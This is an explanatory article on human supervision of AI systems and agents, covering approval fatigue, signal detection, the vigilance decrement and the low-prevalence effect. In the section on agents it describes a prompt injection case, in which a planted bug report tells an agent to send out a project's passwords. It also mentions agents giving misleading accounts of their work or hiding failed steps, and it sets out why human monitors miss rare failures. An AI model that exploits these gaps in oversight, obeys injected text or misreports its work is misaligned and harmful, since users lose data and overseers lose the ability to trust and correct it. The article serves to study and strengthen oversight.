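# Human vigilance in supervising AI systems, and the security risks when it lapses

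## What does a person who supervises an AI system do?

Organisations that use AI systems often assign a person to catch the systems' mistakes. Lawmakers and researchers call this human oversight. The person may watch a system while it runs, approve its actions one by one, check its output or read its records afterwards. The aim is to stop a failure before it does harm, or at least to prevent the same harm from happening again. A *supervisor* is anyone in this role, whether their title is operator, overseer or reviewer.

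In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) put monitoring and intervening at the core of the role. Monitoring means observing the system's behaviour and output against some standard, such as a legal rule or a performance threshold. Intervening means acting on what the monitoring finds, for example by correcting an output, halting a process or passing a case to someone else. They add that oversight does not arise merely from a human being present, so an organisation has to deliberately assign it to someone and train that person.

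Supervision matters for security as well as safety because many AI systems now act in the world. An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by using tools such as a browser, a file system or a command line. It can delete files, move money or send private data to a stranger. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and makers of agents build requests for human permission into their products. These safeguards depend heavily on the person noticing when something is wrong, but in experiments on such requests, participants have missed most of the dangerous ones.

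### Four supervisory jobs

A safety driver sits behind the wheel of a self-driving car, ready to take over. A drone operator does much the same remotely, following video and instrument readings while the aircraft flies its own route. Almost nothing they see calls for action, but when something does, they may have only seconds to respond. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the data protection authority for EU institutions, describes a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky. A person can intervene successfully in such a situation only if they have enough time to react and controls that let them do so.

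A developer who supervises a coding agent answers *approval prompts*, messages in which the agent asks for permission before it acts, for example before it runs a command or changes a file. The agent waits for the answer, so the developer has time to think, but some prompts give little information about the action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the prompts of existing products. Some display only "Allow this action?" Others, including those of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code in its default setting, display the raw text of the command, which a technical user can judge but most other people cannot. Even an expert may learn little from that text. The command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

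The number of approval prompts is a problem in itself. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) offers a thought experiment with two guards for the same coding agent, one of which refers five actions a day to a human reviewer and the other five hundred. The paper argues that the second guard, which most people would call safer, has the worse outcome because the routine requests use up the attention the reviewer needed for the dangerous one. *Approval fatigue*, the habit of approving prompts without reading them, grows with the number of prompts. Some users switch the prompts off rather than answer hundreds of them in a session.

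Other supervisors check finished output. A radiologist reads an AI-written report on a scan and corrects it before anyone treats the patient. A code reviewer reads an agent's changes to a program before they go into the product. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents generate, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible.

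Checking code and approving actions are separate tasks, even when the same developer does both. A command that deletes data or reads a password file may leave no trace in the finished code, so even a perfect code review could miss it. Care in one task also does not seem to carry over to the other. Among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference is small enough to be due to chance. These figures are self-reported by volunteers who do not represent developers at large, and the true rates could well be higher.

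Finally, some supervisors read logs after the event. A senior radiologist might review recorded diagnoses, or a system's designer might look for drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions move away from those the system learned from. This work comes too late to help with the cases under review, but it can prevent later failures and reveal patterns that no single case shows, such as a system treating one group of people worse than another. It also seems to be the supervisory job that developers neglect most. Only 41 of the 203 developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed said that they logged or audited their agents' actions.

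### In the loop and on the loop

Discussions of oversight often use the metaphor of a loop, which is common partly because of the debate about autonomous weapons. The Pentagon distinguishes three arrangements, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs the US Congress. With a human *in the loop*, a weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. With a human *on the loop*, the weapon can engage targets by itself, but an operator monitors it and can halt it. With the human *out of the loop*, the weapon selects and engages targets without further intervention.

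Outside the military, the same terms describe whether a person must act for the system to proceed. A developer answering approval prompts is in the loop because the agent waits for approval. A safety driver is on the loop because the car keeps going unless the driver stops it. As a result, an inattentive safety driver does nothing while the car continues, but an inattentive developer keeps clicking "approve", which an observer would find hard to distinguish from diligent work.

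DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues that the loop concept suited simpler, linear systems and has outlived its usefulness as systems have grown more complex. The use of coding agents partly supports that view. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 63% of developers required approval or warnings before risky actions, and 57% watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. Those two groups must overlap, so at least some developers are in the loop for certain actions and on it for others, perhaps within one session. The terms remain useful for describing a single action, but they can overstate how much control people have over a whole system.

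### The conditions for effective oversight

Putting a person in the loop does not guarantee effective supervision. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the premise that oversight exists to reduce risk, and claim that a supervisor is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

- **Power to intervene** ("causal power"). The supervisor can change what the system does or what follows from it. A factory robot may need a stop button; for a tool that ranks university applicants, the right to disregard its ranking may do. A stop button that does not work is a "pseudo-option" and fails the condition.
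- **Access to the relevant knowledge** ("epistemic access"). The supervisor knows enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which intervention would help. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- **Self-control.** The supervisor can decide on a course of action and carry it through, which includes keeping their attention on the task. Severe lack of sleep can destroy this, and so can the job. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, work so uneventful that a normal person's mind cannot help but wander.
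- **Fitting intentions.** The supervisor wants to reduce the risk. A hiring manager who must both pick the strongest candidates and guard against an unfair selection tool has a conflict of roles that can bend this intention without any ill will.

In practice, supervision can fail because a single condition is missing. When England's exam regulator used an algorithm to set grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied, according to the EDPS, and knowledge and good intentions could not make up for that. A developer asked to approve `python3 setup.py` can stop the command with one click but knows too little to decide whether to do so. By the three-hundredth prompt of the day, the same developer may have both the power and the knowledge but lack the attention.

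Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much of each condition is enough, because a toy-sorting robot and a medical device require different amounts. That is reasonable as philosophy, but an organisation needs measurable criteria to judge whether its supervisors are effective.

### Hits, false alarms and what they measure

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat the supervisor's task as signal detection. Signal detection theory, which comes from the psychology of perception, separates how well a person can tell two kinds of case apart from how readily that person raises an alarm.

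Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, and 10 of them are dangerous. The *base rate*, the share of all cases that are real failures, is 1%. The supervisor flags 8 of the dangerous actions and 50 of the safe ones.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Safe actions | 50 | 940 | 990 |
| All actions | 58 | 942 | 1,000 |

The *hit rate* is the share of real failures that the supervisor flags, which is here 8 out of 10, or 0.80. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases that the supervisor flags, here 50 out of 990, or about 0.05.

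To turn these rates into a measure of skill, the theory assumes that every action gives the supervisor a weak or strong impression of danger. The strength of these impressions follows one bell curve for safe actions and another for dangerous actions, which give stronger impressions on average. Mistakes happen because the curves overlap. The supervisor sets a threshold and raises an alarm whenever an impression is stronger than that.

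The function *z* takes a proportion and gives the point on a standard bell curve that has that proportion of the curve's area to its left. The curve is centred on 0 and has a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. Half the area lies to the left of 0, so z(0.50) is 0. For the supervisor's two rates, z(0.80) is about 0.842 and z(0.05) is about −1.645.

*Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. It measures how well the supervisor can tell failures from harmless cases, whatever their readiness to raise an alarm:

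d′ = z(0.80) − z(0.05) ≈ 0.842 + 1.645 ≈ 2.49

A d′ of zero would mean guessing. The *criterion*, written c, locates the line relative to the midpoint between the peaks. It expresses how much evidence the supervisor wants before raising an alarm, and a higher value means fewer alarms:

c = −½ [z(0.80) + z(0.05)] ≈ −½ (0.842 − 1.645) ≈ 0.40

This supervisor is fairly skilled and slightly reluctant to object, yet only 8 of the 58 alarms, about one in seven, are real. This is because the base rate of dangerous actions is low, so a small share of the many safe actions outnumbers a large share of the few dangerous ones. If only 1 action in 1,000 were dangerous, the same supervisor would still raise about 50 false alarms and catch at most one real failure. A supervisor whose alarms are nearly always false has an obvious reason to raise fewer.

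Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a supervisor's performance in these conditions. The supervisor judges 948 of the 1,000 actions correctly, but a person who approved every action without reading it would judge 990 correctly.

The two measures also distinguish failures that produce the same number of misses. Suppose the supervisor catches 6 dangerous actions instead of 8. If the criterion has risen to about 1.0 and sensitivity is unchanged, false alarms also fall, from 50 to about 13. The supervisor still recognizes danger as well as before but is more reluctant to object. If instead sensitivity has dropped to about 1.3 and the criterion is unchanged, false alarms rise to about 144. The supervisor is then worse at telling dangerous actions from safe ones, and urging them to speak up would mostly add false alarms.

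In the example, someone knows that exactly 10 actions were dangerous, but in ordinary work nobody knows how many failures the supervisor missed. One way to address this is a *planted test*, a harmless fake failure put into the normal flow of work to see whether the supervisor notices it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) call these tests canaries in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* and propose them as direct evidence of whether a supervisor's judgment has worsened.

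### Vigilance decrement, complacency and automation bias

Three terms for lapses of supervision often get mixed up. They describe different things, and a supervisor can suffer from one without the others.

*Vigilance* is the ability to keep watching for rare events over a long period. The *vigilance decrement* is the decline in how well a person detects those events as time on the task increases. It depends on that time rather than on trust in a machine, so a guard watching a camera feed can show it with no AI system involved.

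*Complacency* means checking an automated system less often than its risks warrant, because it usually works. A safety driver whose car has handled the same junction two hundred times may look at a phone in the first minute of a shift, even when fully rested, and is then more likely to miss a problem.

A person with *automation bias* may look at the case and still get it wrong, because they follow the machine's recommendation instead of looking for evidence themselves. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, even among those with experience.

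We can roughly distinguish the vigilance decrement, complacency and automation bias by what would restore detection. If rest would restore it, the problem was probably the decrement. If seeing the system fail a few times would help, complacency is more likely, and if hiding the system's answer until the person has formed a view would help, automation bias is more likely. Real cases are less clear-cut, and the literature does not always separate the terms this way. Sterz and colleagues, for example, discuss under automation bias the tendency to turn to other tasks when a system works reliably, which is closer to complacency as defined above. Approval fatigue differs from all three because it is caused by the number of requests.

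### Why agents are harder to supervise

Most older research on overseeing AI concerned systems that produce a single prediction, such as a risk score or a marked region on a scan. The supervisor had one output to judge and sometimes a fact to check it against. Mitchell and colleagues describe how this changes with agents, which make a plan, pick tools, pass them instructions, read the results and revise the plan. Agents produce text at every stage, faster than a person can meaningfully review it, and early mistakes carry over into later steps. Reading the agent's own summary instead is unreliable, because agents sometimes give misleading accounts of what they did or conceal that a step failed. When several agents work together, a failure can also arise because one did not pass information to another.

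For a radiologist, the thousand actions in the example above would have covered a thousand patients, while a developer might supervise that many actions in a few sessions with a coding agent.

The supervisor of an agent is usually also its user. A safety driver's whole job is to supervise, but a developer also has software to finish, and every approval prompt delays that work. Ordinary use of the product therefore creates the same conflict of roles as in the hiring example. This conflict may also help explain the mixed answers that Wu and colleagues collected: 83% of developers said that agents had reduced their workload, yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding mentally.

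Agents also give attackers a way in, because they read web pages, emails, documents and other people's code as they work, and an attacker may have written some of that text. *Prompt injection* means planting instructions in material that an AI system reads, so that it does the attacker's task instead of its user's. For example, a developer might ask an agent to fix a fault that a stranger has reported, and the report might contain an instruction to collect the project's passwords and send them to an outside address. If the agent complies, the developer may see one more approval prompt for a network connection, in a session that has already needed several legitimate ones. In the survey, 36% of developers said that they often approved access to the internet and other outside services without close review, the highest share for any of the seven types of action.

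## How fast does attention fall during monitoring, and why?

During the Second World War, British aircrews flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, using radar to search for German submarines. The radar operators had extensive training and every reason to do well, but the longer they watched their screens, the more often they missed the blips that marked a submarine. Noyes notes in a short history of the subject that they had been working eight-hour shifts. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study how long a watch should last.

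### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth replaced the radar with a simpler task, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A six-inch pointer moved around a plain white surface like the hand of a clock, one step a second. Participants had to report whenever it skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes. That is about once in every hundred movements, the same as the base rate of dangerous actions in the earlier example.

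Some participants watched the pointer for two hours without a break. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of research relevant to tank crews, reports that accuracy had fallen by about 10% after 30 minutes and then declined more slowly for the rest of the session. The need to keep looking seems to have been the only cause of this modest loss.

Mackworth also varied the conditions. A half-hour break after the first half-hour restored performance completely. Other participants watched the clock while waiting for instructions by telephone. Waiting made them worse overall, but their detections rose sharply after the only message, which came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. A third group had a second display on which an aircraft supposedly entered a danger zone. Mackworth told them to be on high alert and expect more signals while it was there, but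 this made no difference. Any explanation of the decrement has to account for the fact that a phone call could restore much of the lost performance.

Later researchers repeated the finding with flashing lights, radar pips, tones and other signals. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 of these studies and concluded that nearly all of the decline happens within about 35 minutes. The decline was small when the signal stayed still and larger when the eye had to follow a moving one, which he attributed to eye fatigue on top of any loss of attention. Mackworth's pointer moved, so if Teichner is right, eye fatigue may account for part of the decline Mackworth found.

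Teichner thought poorly of the studies he reviewed because most gave participants hardly any practice, few measured how well people detected the signal when fresh, and many averaged their results over blocks of 10 to 30 minutes, which hides the steepest part of the decline. In a later analysis cited by the National Academies, he found that at least half of the final loss occurs in the first 15 minutes. In especially demanding tasks, the decline can begin within the first few minutes.

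### Task features that steepen the decline

The National Academies identify the *event rate* as the most powerful influence. This is the number of events per minute that the observer must inspect, whether or not they are signals. People detect fewer signals at a fast event rate, and their performance usually declines more steeply. Experiments, including Parasuraman's in 1979, found that detection was worse at the faster rate even when the share of events that were signals stayed the same, so the effect is not only due to signals being rarer.

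Observers also do worse when events arrive at irregular intervals, because they have to watch continuously, whereas regular intervals let them relax for a moment between events. Faint signals are easier to miss, as are brief ones, with detection improving as signals lengthen to about four seconds. Observers also perform worse when they are unsure where a signal will appear, and their attention drifts towards the parts of a display where they expect one. Detection tends to decline less over time for sounds than for visual signals.

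The loss of sensitivity in particular seems to depend on difficulty. Parasuraman tied it to tasks in which events come quickly and people must compare each one with a standard held in memory. A meta-analysis by See, Howe, Warm and Dember (1995) likewise found larger losses in more difficult tasks. On this evidence, a coding agent's scrolling output is hard to monitor. The lines arrive quickly and irregularly, a dangerous one looks much like the others, and the supervisor may have to remember the agent's assigned task in order to recognise it.

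### What a fall in hits can mean

Suppose the hit rate of the supervisor in the earlier example falls from 0.80 to 0.60 over an hour of monitoring. The table compares three possible causes.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 0.80 | 0.05 | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| Later, with lower sensitivity | 0.60 | 0.05 | 1.90 | 0.70 |
| Later, with a stricter criterion | 0.60 | 0.013 | 2.48 | 0.99 |
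| Later, not looking a quarter of the time | 0.60 | 0.0375 | 2.03 | 0.76 |

If the false-alarm rate stays at 0.05, d′ falls from 2.49 to 1.90, a loss of sensitivity. The criterion c rises only because it is measured from the midpoint between the two curves, which have moved closer together. A safe action must still look just as suspicious as before to trigger an alarm. The remedy is to change the task, for example by making dangerous actions stand out, slowing the flow, or displaying the user's original instruction so that nobody has to remember it.

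If false alarms have also fallen, to about 0.013, only the criterion has moved, and the supervisor's greater reluctance to object may be reasonable. Gawron (2019), in *The Watching*, gives the standard formula for the best threshold:

β = [P(safe) ÷ P(dangerous)] × [(value of a correct approval + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

Here β expresses the threshold as a ratio, which is how many times more likely a dangerous action must be than a safe one to produce a given impression before the supervisor raises an alarm. With these bell curves, β equals e raised to the power d′ × c, and it rises from about 2.7 at the start of the watch to about 11.6 an hour later. When 1% of actions are dangerous, the first bracket is 99. A threshold of 2.7 is therefore right for a supervisor who considers the stakes of a dangerous action, hit or miss, to be about 36 times those of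 a safe one, while 11.6 is right for one who considers them 8 or 9 times as high. An organisation that disagrees with the second valuation can change it by telling supervisors how much harm a miss does or by making false alarms less of a nuisance.

The last row of the table describes a supervisor who has the same skill and threshold as at the start but is not paying attention for a quarter of the time. Hits and false alarms both fall by a quarter. The formulas then give a lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion, although neither has changed. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, stress this possibility, which researchers raised as early as 1963. The usual two measures cannot detect it. A supervisor in this state needs a reason or a reminder to pay attention, and until they do, clearer displays or different incentives for raising alarms will not help.

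### Sensitivity, criterion or lapses?

The first two experiments on whether sensitivity falls during a watch produced opposite results. In 1963 Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory asked observers how confident they were in each report and concluded that the criterion for reporting a signal rises over a watch while sensitivity stays constant. Klein and Feltmate point out that hits did not decline in that study, so it was an odd basis for explaining why they do. In the same year Jane Mackworth and Taylor had people watch a steadily moving clock hand for brief pauses and found that sensitivity (d′) fell. It fell even when participants had to choose which of several alternatives contained the signal, so reluctance to report could not explain the decline.

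Broadbent and Gregory tried again in 1965, with a flash every 3.5 seconds and occasional brighter flashes as signals, and again found no fall in sensitivity (d′). They suggested that sensitivity falls only in tasks that require difficult sensory adjustments. Klein and Feltmate reject this because Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a decline in both easy and hard versions of their task, and Broadbent and Gregory's task was between those versions in difficulty. By 1970, one review had listed more than ten studies that found no decline in sensitivity. Several of the studies that did find a decline came from Mackworth and Taylor and used the same kind of clock.

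One attempt to reconcile the results attributes the differences to event rate. At slow rates people mostly become more reluctant to report, and at fast rates they also lose sensitivity. The National Academies take much the same view, limiting true perceptual loss to extremely demanding situations. But the evidence for sensitivity loss has a statistical weakness that Teichner had already identified. Most people in these experiments raise almost no false alarms, and d′ is very unstable when false alarms are that rare. If an observer raises one false alarm in 100 harmless events, the z-score of the false-alarm rate is −2.33. With two false alarms it is −2.05. The extra false alarm therefore lowers d′ by 0.27, nearly half the drop in the second row of the table. With no false alarms, d′ has no finite value.

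In a more informative method, researchers vary the signal from obvious to barely visible and plot how often people report it at each strength. This *psychometric curve* can separate the three causes. A stricter criterion shifts the curve sideways, because people need a stronger signal before they report one. Lower sensitivity makes the curve less steep. Lapses of attention lower its top end, because a person who is not looking misses even an obvious signal.

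McCarley and Yamani used this method in 2021 and found all three changes, with observers becoming more conservative, less sensitive and more prone to lapses. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that later studies with the same approach confirmed only the change in criterion and the lapses. On present evidence, those two are the likelier causes when a supervisor starts to miss things. A person who can still recognise danger needs no retraining, but because attention also lapses, making a warning more obvious will not always be enough.

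### Depleted resources

Psychologists disagree about what drives these changes. The best-known account treats attention as a limited mental resource that continuous use drains faster than it recovers. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews defended this account in a 2008 paper whose title describes vigilance as hard mental work. Consistent with this account, observers rate monitoring as demanding and frustrating, and Gawron quotes an earlier paper in which Warm and colleagues call underload "a myth". The account also predicts a steeper decline on harder tasks, which See and colleagues found for sensitivity.

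Resource theory has more trouble explaining how quickly performance recovers. Sharpe and Tyndall, in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, object that the theory cannot easily explain why attention returns after a brief break or a change in the task, or why attention sometimes declines almost at once. Mackworth's telephone message is also hard to explain, because it improved detection without giving anyone a rest. A defender could reply that the message made people use reserves they had been holding back, but unless someone can measure those reserves independently, that reply would fit almost any result.

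Results from complex displays are also hard to explain. Adams and his colleagues had people monitor between 6 and 36 sources at once for several hours. The observers missed a fair number of signals throughout, but their performance showed little or no decline. If effort drains attention, their attention should have run out early. Yet Jerison found that when people watched three displays instead of one, the decline began with the first signal. Later work suggested that extra mental demand helps only up to a rather low level, beyond which performance worsens and the decline returns. The National Academies describe the whole matter as perplexing, and the findings remain a poor basis for advice on how busy a supervisor should be.

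### Boredom, habit and expectation

A rival view is that attention falls because monitoring is too undemanding. Robertson and colleagues proposed in 1997 that repetition makes responding automatic, so the mind wanders and the observer keeps responding without noticing what is in front of them. This matches how people describe zoning out, and it would explain why an interruption helps. A developer who keeps clicking "approve" would be a typical example.

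However, Sharpe and Tyndall note that the decrement also occurs in complex, engaging tasks that people cannot do automatically. A 1981 experiment by Fisk and Schneider is even harder to reconcile with the theory. They trained people over several hundred trials until detecting a particular signal became automatic, and performance on those signals stayed stable throughout the session. Performance declined only on tasks that still needed deliberate effort. Detecting a signal automatically is a different habit from clicking automatically, though, and the result protects a supervisor only if dangerous actions look alike from one day to the next.

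An older explanation, related to the boredom account, attributes the decline to falling arousal, the body's general state of wakefulness. Gawron cites physiological recordings that show lower arousal when detection is poor, and evidence that stimulants, loud noise and the threat of electric shock reduce the decline. But attention declines more in newly trained operators than in experienced ones, even though the new operators seem more motivated and aroused.

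This may be because trainers present many signals in a short time, so a new operator arrives expecting many more than occur on the job and gradually learns to report fewer. An observer who reports less often may then conclude that signals are rarer, become stricter, and miss more of the weak ones, which seems to confirm the conclusion. Gawron calls this the vicious circle hypothesis. It accounts well for a rising criterion but doesn't explain why people would miss an obvious signal.

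The evidence on training is also mixed. According to Gawron, exposing trainees to fewer signals reduced their later decline. The National Academies cite several studies in which people who trained with frequent signals performed better afterwards, whatever signal rate they then faced. Both could be true, since a person can decline more steeply from a higher starting point, but the findings imply opposite advice about how many signals to use in training.

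### Failing control

Thomson, Besner and Smilek proposed a compromise in 2015. In their *resource-control* account, executive control, the ability to keep attention on the task and suppress competing thoughts, weakens while the supply of attention stays the same. A growing share of attention therefore goes to the person's own concerns. On this view, bored and exhausted observers both have enough attention to do the job but not enough control to keep it there.

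This account fits the psychometric evidence on lapses better than the older ones. It also explains the telephone call, which could have restored control without restoring any resource, and it suggests that people can learn to manage their attention. Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, doubt that they can. They argue that if better strategies reliably offset the decrement at work, decades of field and laboratory research would look different. That is a fair point against relying on strategy alone, but it leaves open whether control or some deeper capacity fails.

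### Is unbroken attention impossible?

Sharpe and Tyndall argue, mainly from neuroscience, that perfect vigilance is impossible in principle for humans. Attention seems to work in pulses, with perception getting slightly better and worse several times a second. Activity in the brain networks that support focused attention also fluctuates. Another network, active during rest and mind-wandering, supports memory and creative thinking and cannot simply stay off. Brief lapses and even moments of sleep become more common the longer a person works on a task.

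Elite soldiers and experienced meditators can stay focused for unusually long periods, people in a state of "flow" report deep absorption, and the drug modafinil reduces the vigilance decrement. Sharpe and Tyndall argue that these apparent exceptions reflect better management of attention within the same limits, since close measurement still finds fluctuations. This explanation risks treating any success, however impressive, as good management and never as evidence against the limit.

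The claim is probably true but less useful than it sounds. Nobody needs a supervisor who never lapses, and a flicker several times a second matters little to a developer who has a minute to read a prompt. A constant flicker also doesn't explain a decline, because it would produce the same rate of misses in the first minute as in the sixtieth. To explain Mackworth's curve, Sharpe and Tyndall need the slower processes to get worse with time, and the evidence for a fixed limit on those is weaker.

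Sharpe himself is more cautious in the 2026 paper with Horne and Blacker. They say that whether firm limits exist is an open empirical question, accept that motivation has a modest effect, and suggest that the distinction between hard and soft limits may be too simple. They still propose that, if training and willpower extend attention only a little, organisations should set monitoring periods that people can manage. The field has no agreed standard for how long those periods should be.

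### From the laboratory to the workplace

Some researchers have long suspected that the decrement is largely a product of the laboratory, in which case these findings would matter less. Mackie (1987) warned against generalising too readily from such experiments. He and later Casner and Schooler, who studied airline pilots, observed that people who monitor for a living often get breaks from the task, when they talk, make notes or deal with something else, and these may be enough to prevent much of the decline. Hancock (2013) argued that experimenters create the decrement by giving people a tedious display and no say over what they do, conditions that a real workplace need not reproduce.

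More realistic simulations partly support this view. In one, 131 students each supervised four simulated drones for two hours. Software proposed answers to two kinds of image task, and the students confirmed or corrected them. On the harder task, telling enemy tanks from similar-looking friendly ones, students with unreliable software stayed accurate for about 45 minutes. Their accuracy then declined for an hour and recovered sharply in the final 15 minutes, when they could see on the map that the mission was nearly over. Accuracy on the easier task, counting symbols, held up better. The decline came later than on Mackworth's clock, and the late recovery suggests that reduced effort caused part of it. Real drone crews may be more motivated than these students, but they also work far longer shifts.

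Sharpe, Horne and Blacker accept that experience, feedback and task structure affect how much people's performance declines at work. But they cite a review of occupational research that found declines within 5 to 15 minutes in military, healthcare, nuclear, air traffic control and lifeguarding settings. Among lifeguards, the decline began after as little as five minutes, and experience reduced it without eliminating it. Sharpe and colleagues' claim that time on task explains most of the variation in performance is too strong. It rests on partial eta squared, a statistic that leaves out variation due to other factors and, when researchers test the same people repeatedly, stable differences between those people. A large value shows that a decline is consistent, but the decline may still be small.

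Among supervisors of AI systems, those on the loop have the job most like watching Mackworth's clock. A safety driver gets few of the informal breaks that Mackie had in mind, because looking away is dangerous. A developer answering approval prompts can do other work between them and cannot overlook a prompt, only its contents. A developer who lets the agent run and watches its output has a job much closer to Mackworth's task. The experiments on agents described later address whether approvals also get worse over a session.

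## Why do supervisors miss more of the failures of a reliable system?

A supervisor can miss a failure in the first minute of a shift, before attention has had time to fade, because the system rarely fails. People want more evidence before they report something rare, and they check a machine less often when it usually works. If the machine does the work for long enough, they may also lose track of what it is doing and eventually lose the skill to judge it.

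### Rare targets

Airport screeners look for knives in luggage and radiologists look for tumours in mammograms, but nearly everything they inspect is harmless. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, tested whether rarity itself makes people miss targets. Participants searched for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

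Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*, and it also occurs in people whose job is to search. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found it in security officers. In *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found that specialists in reading mammograms missed 30% of cancers in ordinary clinical work but only 12% of the same cancers in an experiment where cancers were common. The stakes may explain some of that difference, because a false alarm sends a healthy patient for more tests only in the clinic.

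People can miss a much larger share of targets that are even rarer. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players also had less practice with the rarest items, so they may have been worse at recognising them.

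The game resembles the supervision of AI agents in one respect, because agents can also fail in many different ways. Even if 1% of an agent's actions are dangerous, it may send a password file to a stranger only once in 10,000 actions.

### What an ideal supervisor would do

Even a supervisor who used the evidence as well as possible would miss a larger share of failures as they became rarer. Suppose an action gives the supervisor some impression of danger. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more likely a failure is than a harmless action to give that impression. If p is the base rate of failures, the odds that this action is a failure are the likelihood ratio multiplied by p ÷ (1 − p).

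A supervisor who wants to keep the expected cost down should raise an alarm when those odds, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. That happens when the likelihood ratio is greater than

β = [(1 − p) ÷ p] × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

This is the earlier formula for the best threshold, without the values of correct decisions. With the two bell curves of signal detection theory, the criterion and the hit rate follow:

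c = ln β ÷ d′

hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and Φ, the inverse of z, gives the share of a standard bell curve to the left of a point. The false-alarm rate is Φ(−d′/2 − c).

The table gives the expected results for 10,000 actions. The supervisor has a d′ of 2.5, about the same as in the first example, and a miss counts as 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

| Share of actions that fail | Failures | β | c | Hit rate | Failures missed | False alarms |
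|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 89.5% | 10.5 | 1,053 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9.99 | 0.92 | 62.9% | 3.7 | 150 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 99.99 | 1.84 | 27.7% | 0.7 | 10 |

The hit rate falls from about 89% to about 28%, even though the supervisor is just as skilled and as concerned about misses as before. To keep it at 89% in the last row, the supervisor would have to raise more than 1,000 false alarms to catch an average of 0.9 failures. If supervisors' hit rate drops after an organisation upgrades its AI system, they have not necessarily become careless.

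The number of missed failures still falls, from 10.5 to 0.7. Reliability therefore helps overall, as long as no attacker chooses when the failures occur.

The size of the drop depends on how easy failures are to recognise. With a d′ of 5, the hit rate falls only from 99% to 94% between the first and last rows. This may explain an exception in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, an experiment in which even novices were no more likely to miss rare lesions than common ones. The researchers suggest that the task was relatively easy. A supervisor who sees only the raw text of a command has a much harder task.

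### Strict judgement or a wandering mind?

The ideal supervisor changes only the criterion, and people seem to do much the same. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between searches in which about half of the displays contained a target and searches in which 1–30% did. When targets were rare, people's criterion was stricter by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, but their sensitivity did not change reliably. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably.

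The true shift is probably smaller. Small studies reported more extreme results than large ones, which can happen when journals prefer striking findings, and more than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons lacked usable data. The shift was also larger in experiments that told people whether each answer was right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that no target was present, so people learn not to expect one.

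Supervisors of AI systems seldom get feedback like that. A developer who approves a harmful action may not find out for months, if ever. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people shift in the opposite direction and start counting milder cases as part of the rare category. Caruso and colleagues note that this reversal does not reliably appear in visual search. Supervisors who never learn how their decisions turned out may therefore be less strict about what they count as harmful than the laboratory figures suggest.

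Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, offer a different explanation. They analysed data from 60 people who searched online for a T among Ls on 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for some participants and in half for the others. After a quarter of the searches, the program asked participants whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and once the statistical models accounted for this, the rarity of the targets explained little more. Dewis and colleagues do not attribute the whole effect to mind wandering, partly because their best models were often only slightly better than the alternatives.

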